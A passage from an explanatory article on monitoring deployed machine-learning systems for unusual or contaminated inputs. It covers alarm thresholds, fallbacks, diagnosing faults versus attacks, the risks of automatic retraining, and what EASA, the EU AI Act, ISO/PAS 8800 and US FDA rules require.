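The false-alarm rate then changes whenever ordinary inputs do. For the scores in the table, a threshold of 3.09 gives a rate of 0.1%. If a new camera raises every ordinary score by half a standard deviation, the rate rises to 0.48%, and reviewers will notice that the service gets about 4,800 false alarms a day instead of 999.

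A downward shift in scores is easier to overlook because fewer alarms in the log can look like an improvement. If all scores fall by half a standard deviation, false alarms drop to about 165 a day, but the detection rate also drops from 14% to 6%.

Recalculating the threshold from recent inputs keeps the alarm rate roughly constant, even when more inputs should raise alarms. A threshold at the 99.9th percentile of last week's scores flags about 0.1% of similar inputs. If out-of-distribution or adversarial inputs rise to 1% of the stream and are included in the reference data, the detector can catch at most a tenth of them. Operators can avoid this by recalculating only from inputs that someone has checked, including a random sample of those that raised no alarm.

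### What a single alarm justifies

At the stricter threshold, a single alarm still has an 83% chance of being false. It can justify a response that takes little effort and affects only that input, such as rejecting it, taking another reading or asking a person, but it does little to justify changing the model or grounding a fleet.

Rejection works well when another input will soon follow. A landing system can skip one frame, but a service that rejects a customer's letter still has to handle it some other way. Asking a person takes time, and an aircraft three nautical miles out at 140 knots will land in about 77 seconds. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, stresses that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and lists training, alerts, override and recovery among the things to work out.

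If conditions persist, the operator can wait for several alarms before acting, for example on at least three of five consecutive frames. With a 5% false-alarm rate and a 40% detection rate per frame, and independent errors, this rule has a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% and a detection rate of 32%. That is better than the 20% in the opening example. Real frames are not independent, since an odd but harmless runway may trigger alarms on all five, so the improvement would be smaller. A single tampered frame also never triggers the rule.

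A fallback is a simpler way to do the task or to stop safely. In one design that Hodge and colleagues describe, switching logic calculates which states the system could reach in the next moments and hands control from the learned controller to a safety controller if any of them might be unsafe. The fallback should not rely on the input that caused the alarm, since a conventional controller that steers by the same fogged camera adds little protection.

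EASA's 2024 guidance gives the example of an AI assistant that pilots can talk to in natural language. When cockpit noise or stress makes speech recognition unreliable, the assistant should be able to switch to fixed procedural phrases or, if speech no longer works, to screens and controls. It should announce the change, confirm that the alternative is working and offer a way back. EASA does not accept simply muting the assistant.

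All these responses depend on the alarm arriving in time. Hodge and colleagues found that very few papers report how long a detector takes to run, and even fewer report its worst-case time.

### What a sustained rise justifies

The service with the stricter threshold averages 1,199 alarms a day. If inputs are independent, the daily count typically varies by about 35 either way by chance, so a day with 1,400 alarms is worth investigating.

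Operators cannot tell what caused a rise in alarms from the count alone. The count would reach about 1,400 if the number of contaminated inputs doubled from 1,000 to 2,000, or if the false-alarm rate rose from 0.1% to 0.12% with no additional contamination.

During the investigation, the operator can limit the conditions in which the system is used. For example, an airline could stop using the landing system in mist. This is easier to reverse than retraining and doesn't require certainty about the cause. According to Hodge and colleagues, engineers already do something similar before deployment, refining the requirements or reducing the ODD when they find conditions that the data cover poorly.

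A lasting change in the inputs may require more training data and probably full retraining, possibly with a different algorithm. Hodge and colleagues point out that the change also affects the safety case, which is the documented argument, with its evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment.

Suppose the safety case for the landing system rests on three claims: the network finds the runway in clear daylight, mist is rare at the airports the system serves, and the detector catches most misty images. A sustained rise in alarms may mean that mist is common. In that case, the test results for clear daylight are still valid, but the argument that relied on mist being rare fails. If the developers then retrain the network on misty images, the old test results no longer describe the network in use. Retraining also changes the network's features, so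 the developers have to refit any detector that uses those features and set a new threshold.

For this reason, Hodge and colleagues have developers return to the first stage of development and revise the ODD and the safety requirements before collecting data and retraining. They also want developers to have an update strategy before deployment that covers the immediate action after an alert, an assessment of its impact and the steps to fix the problem.

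### Finding the cause

Hodge and colleagues use road signs to show how similar failures can need different remedies. A Chinese sign is outside the operational design domain (ODD) of a car developed for Europe. A rare European sign is within the ODD, but the training data may contain too few examples of it. The network may also have failed to learn a third sign because of how its developers trained it. More data would help with the rare sign, but the developers have to decide whether the car should drive in China before they address the Chinese one.

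The list of causes also includes changes outside the model. A camera may blur, a mounting may loosen and vibrate, or a module that expects Celsius may receive Fahrenheit. A car built for American roads may be driven in Britain, and a hospital robot that used to work with staff may start to meet patients.

The table suggests evidence that helps to separate a fault, a changed population and an attack.

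| Evidence | Broken sensor or software | Changed population | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where alarms occur | One device, or all devices after an update | Many devices at one site or in one season | Often a few accounts, documents or network addresses |
| Comparison with a second instrument | The two disagree | The two agree | They disagree if the attacker altered only one |
| A known test input through the same device | Gives an unusual score | Gives its usual score | Usually gives its usual score |
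| Inspection of flagged inputs | The same defect in input after input | Valid inputs that an expert can interpret | Near-copies, hidden instructions or small variations on one input |
| The model's errors | Follow the defect | Concentrated in the new group | Tend to benefit someone |

Replaying old inputs is another useful test. If last month's images now get different scores, the software has changed. If they get the same scores, the cause is more likely to be in the new inputs or the sensor. Some faults also leave an exact pattern. For example, a temperature sensor that switches from Celsius to Fahrenheit turns readings of 10, 20 and 30 degrees into 50, 68 and 86, a pattern that a change in the weather would not produce.

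The speed of a change is another clue to its cause, but a weaker one. Hodge and colleagues contrast a lighting failure in a warehouse, which changes a robot's images at once, with plants that slowly grow in front of an agricultural robot. But a lens can also get dirty slowly, and a new group of patients can arrive suddenly when a nearby hospital closes.

None of this evidence can rule out an adaptive attacker, who can spread inputs over many accounts or imitate a faulty camera. If a successful attack would be very harmful, it is safer to treat an unexplained rise as a possible attack until the evidence points to another cause.

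### Why automatic retraining is dangerous

If a system retrains itself every night on the inputs that raised alarms, anyone who can trigger an alarm can place material in its next training set. Training on these inputs seems efficient because they differ most from the existing training data, but they are also more likely than average to be contaminated. In the opening example, 0.1% of the stream is contaminated, compared with 17% of the inputs flagged at the stricter threshold.

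The labels are a second weakness, because without a person to check them, the system may use the model's own answers as labels. If a dirty lens makes a drone miss people on its landing site, retraining would then teach the model that such images contain nobody.

Retraining the detector on the same inputs can hide the problem. The detector learns that images from a dirty lens are normal, so the alarm rate returns to its usual level and the operator may conclude that the repair worked. Hodge and colleagues insist that the training data should contain no OOD inputs. They cite Humblot-Renaux and colleagues, who tested 20 detection methods on classifiers trained with unreliable labels and found that detection clearly got worse. Many of the methods could not separate misclassified ordinary images from OOD ones.

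A safer process keeps flagged inputs separate until someone has established where they came from and a person or an independent instrument has labelled them. The developers then compare the new model with the old one on a fixed test set that excludes recent inputs, and keep the old model as a fallback. If the cause was a broken sensor, they should usually repair it and leave the model unchanged.

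### What official texts ask for

Official texts vary in how much detail they give on how developers should monitor AI systems, but none of the provisions in the table sets a minimum detection rate or a maximum false-alarm rate.

| Text | Legal force | Detection of contaminated inputs | Performance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA guidance, 2024 | Guidance for companies that seek approval | Asks for monitoring of inputs against the ODD | Left to the developer |
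| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Binding, but postponed | Requires measures against attacks "where appropriate", including detection | Must be "appropriate"; the developer declares its accuracy |
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Binding, but postponed | Requires monitoring of performance, without prescribing an input detector | None |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | Depends on the manufacturer's safety analysis | Left to the manufacturer |
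| US rules for medical devices | Binding on incident reports; mostly guidance on monitoring | No general requirement for an input detector | No general level |

#### Aviation

EASA's guidance is the most specific about inputs. It calls on developers to build in a check that the system's inputs stay within the operational design domain (ODD), in both range and distribution. Checking the range alone is not enough, because every altitude on a flight can be within the permitted range while the mix of altitudes differs from the one assumed in development. Separate objectives cover the model's outputs and its confidence in them.

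The developer should also arrange for the results to be recorded. The recordings should show the nature, time and severity of each deviation and contain enough detail to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs. EASA names three uses for them: the operator's own safety management, the developer's continuing assessment and the investigation of accidents. Its example for the developer is detecting that inputs have drifted from the original assumptions about the ODD. The team that tested monitors in two British hospital trusts learned that diagnosis needs such records when it lost data after 30 days.

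EASA describes the document as a first set of objectives, not as definitive guidance. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) identifies defining the ODD as a key remaining challenge, because the guidance offers limited help in turning assumptions about the whole system into requirements for the model. If the ODD's limits are poorly defined, an input monitor that checks them will be less reliable.

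In November 2025 EASA extended this work with NPA 2025-07, a proposed amendment to its rules that gives detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA presents it as a response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026, but EASA's overview for the September 2026 conference lists only the first.

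In June 2026 EASA also released a proposed new issue of its guidance, with comments due by 12 August. It adds "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. When there is no pilot to respond to an alarm, the system needs an automatic fallback.

The September overview suggests questions for authorities to ask developers, including how they detect and manage data drift, cyber threats and unexpected behaviour after deployment. It does not specify what a sufficient answer would be.

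#### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. The instructions for use must declare the level of accuracy, and the European Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those arising in their environment, and backup and fail-safe plans are possible ways to achieve this.

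The article is more explicit about attacks. Technical measures must, where appropriate, prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks, including adversarial inputs and the manipulation of training data. For systems that continue to learn in use, developers must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. This requirement addresses part of the danger of automatic retraining. Fog and other natural shifts fall under the general duty of resilience, which a developer might meet by making the model more robust instead of adding a detector.

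Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the provider, usually the developer, to set up a monitoring system in proportion to the risk. The provider must actively collect and analyse performance data throughout the AI system's life and use them to check that the system still complies with the Act. A test for drift could be part of the monitoring plan, but so could user reports and periodic checks on labelled data.

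These duties do not apply yet. As The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. For aviation, EASA instead writes the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into its own rules. Those requirements include Article 15 but not Article 72.

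#### Road vehicles

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 8800, on safety-related AI in road vehicles, in 2024. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. Manufacturers follow it voluntarily unless a contract or regulator requires it. The specification supplements existing standards on electronic faults and on functions that are unsafe even when nothing has broken.

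The specification covers the whole life of an AI component, including data, testing, the safety argument and measures during operation. The manufacturer derives the safety requirements from an analysis of its own vehicle. If that analysis shows that unfamiliar inputs could cause a collision, a detector is one possible measure, and the manufacturer has to justify how well the detector needs to work.

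#### Medical devices in the United States

US regulation 21 CFR Part 803 requires manufacturers to report to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when they learn that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report malfunctions that would be likely to do so if they recurred. These duties begin after something has gone wrong, and the regulation does not require a detector that would have warned of it.

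In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommended that developers describe how they will monitor an AI device's performance after release and look for causes of a decline, such as data drift. Such guidance does not bind manufacturers, but the FDA can impose monitoring conditions on particular devices.

US law also provides for retraining. Under a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer can ask the FDA to authorise specified future changes and the method for making and testing them. It can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. A manufacturer can use this to respond to a lasting shift in the patient population, but it must set the criteria for data, labels and tests beforehand.
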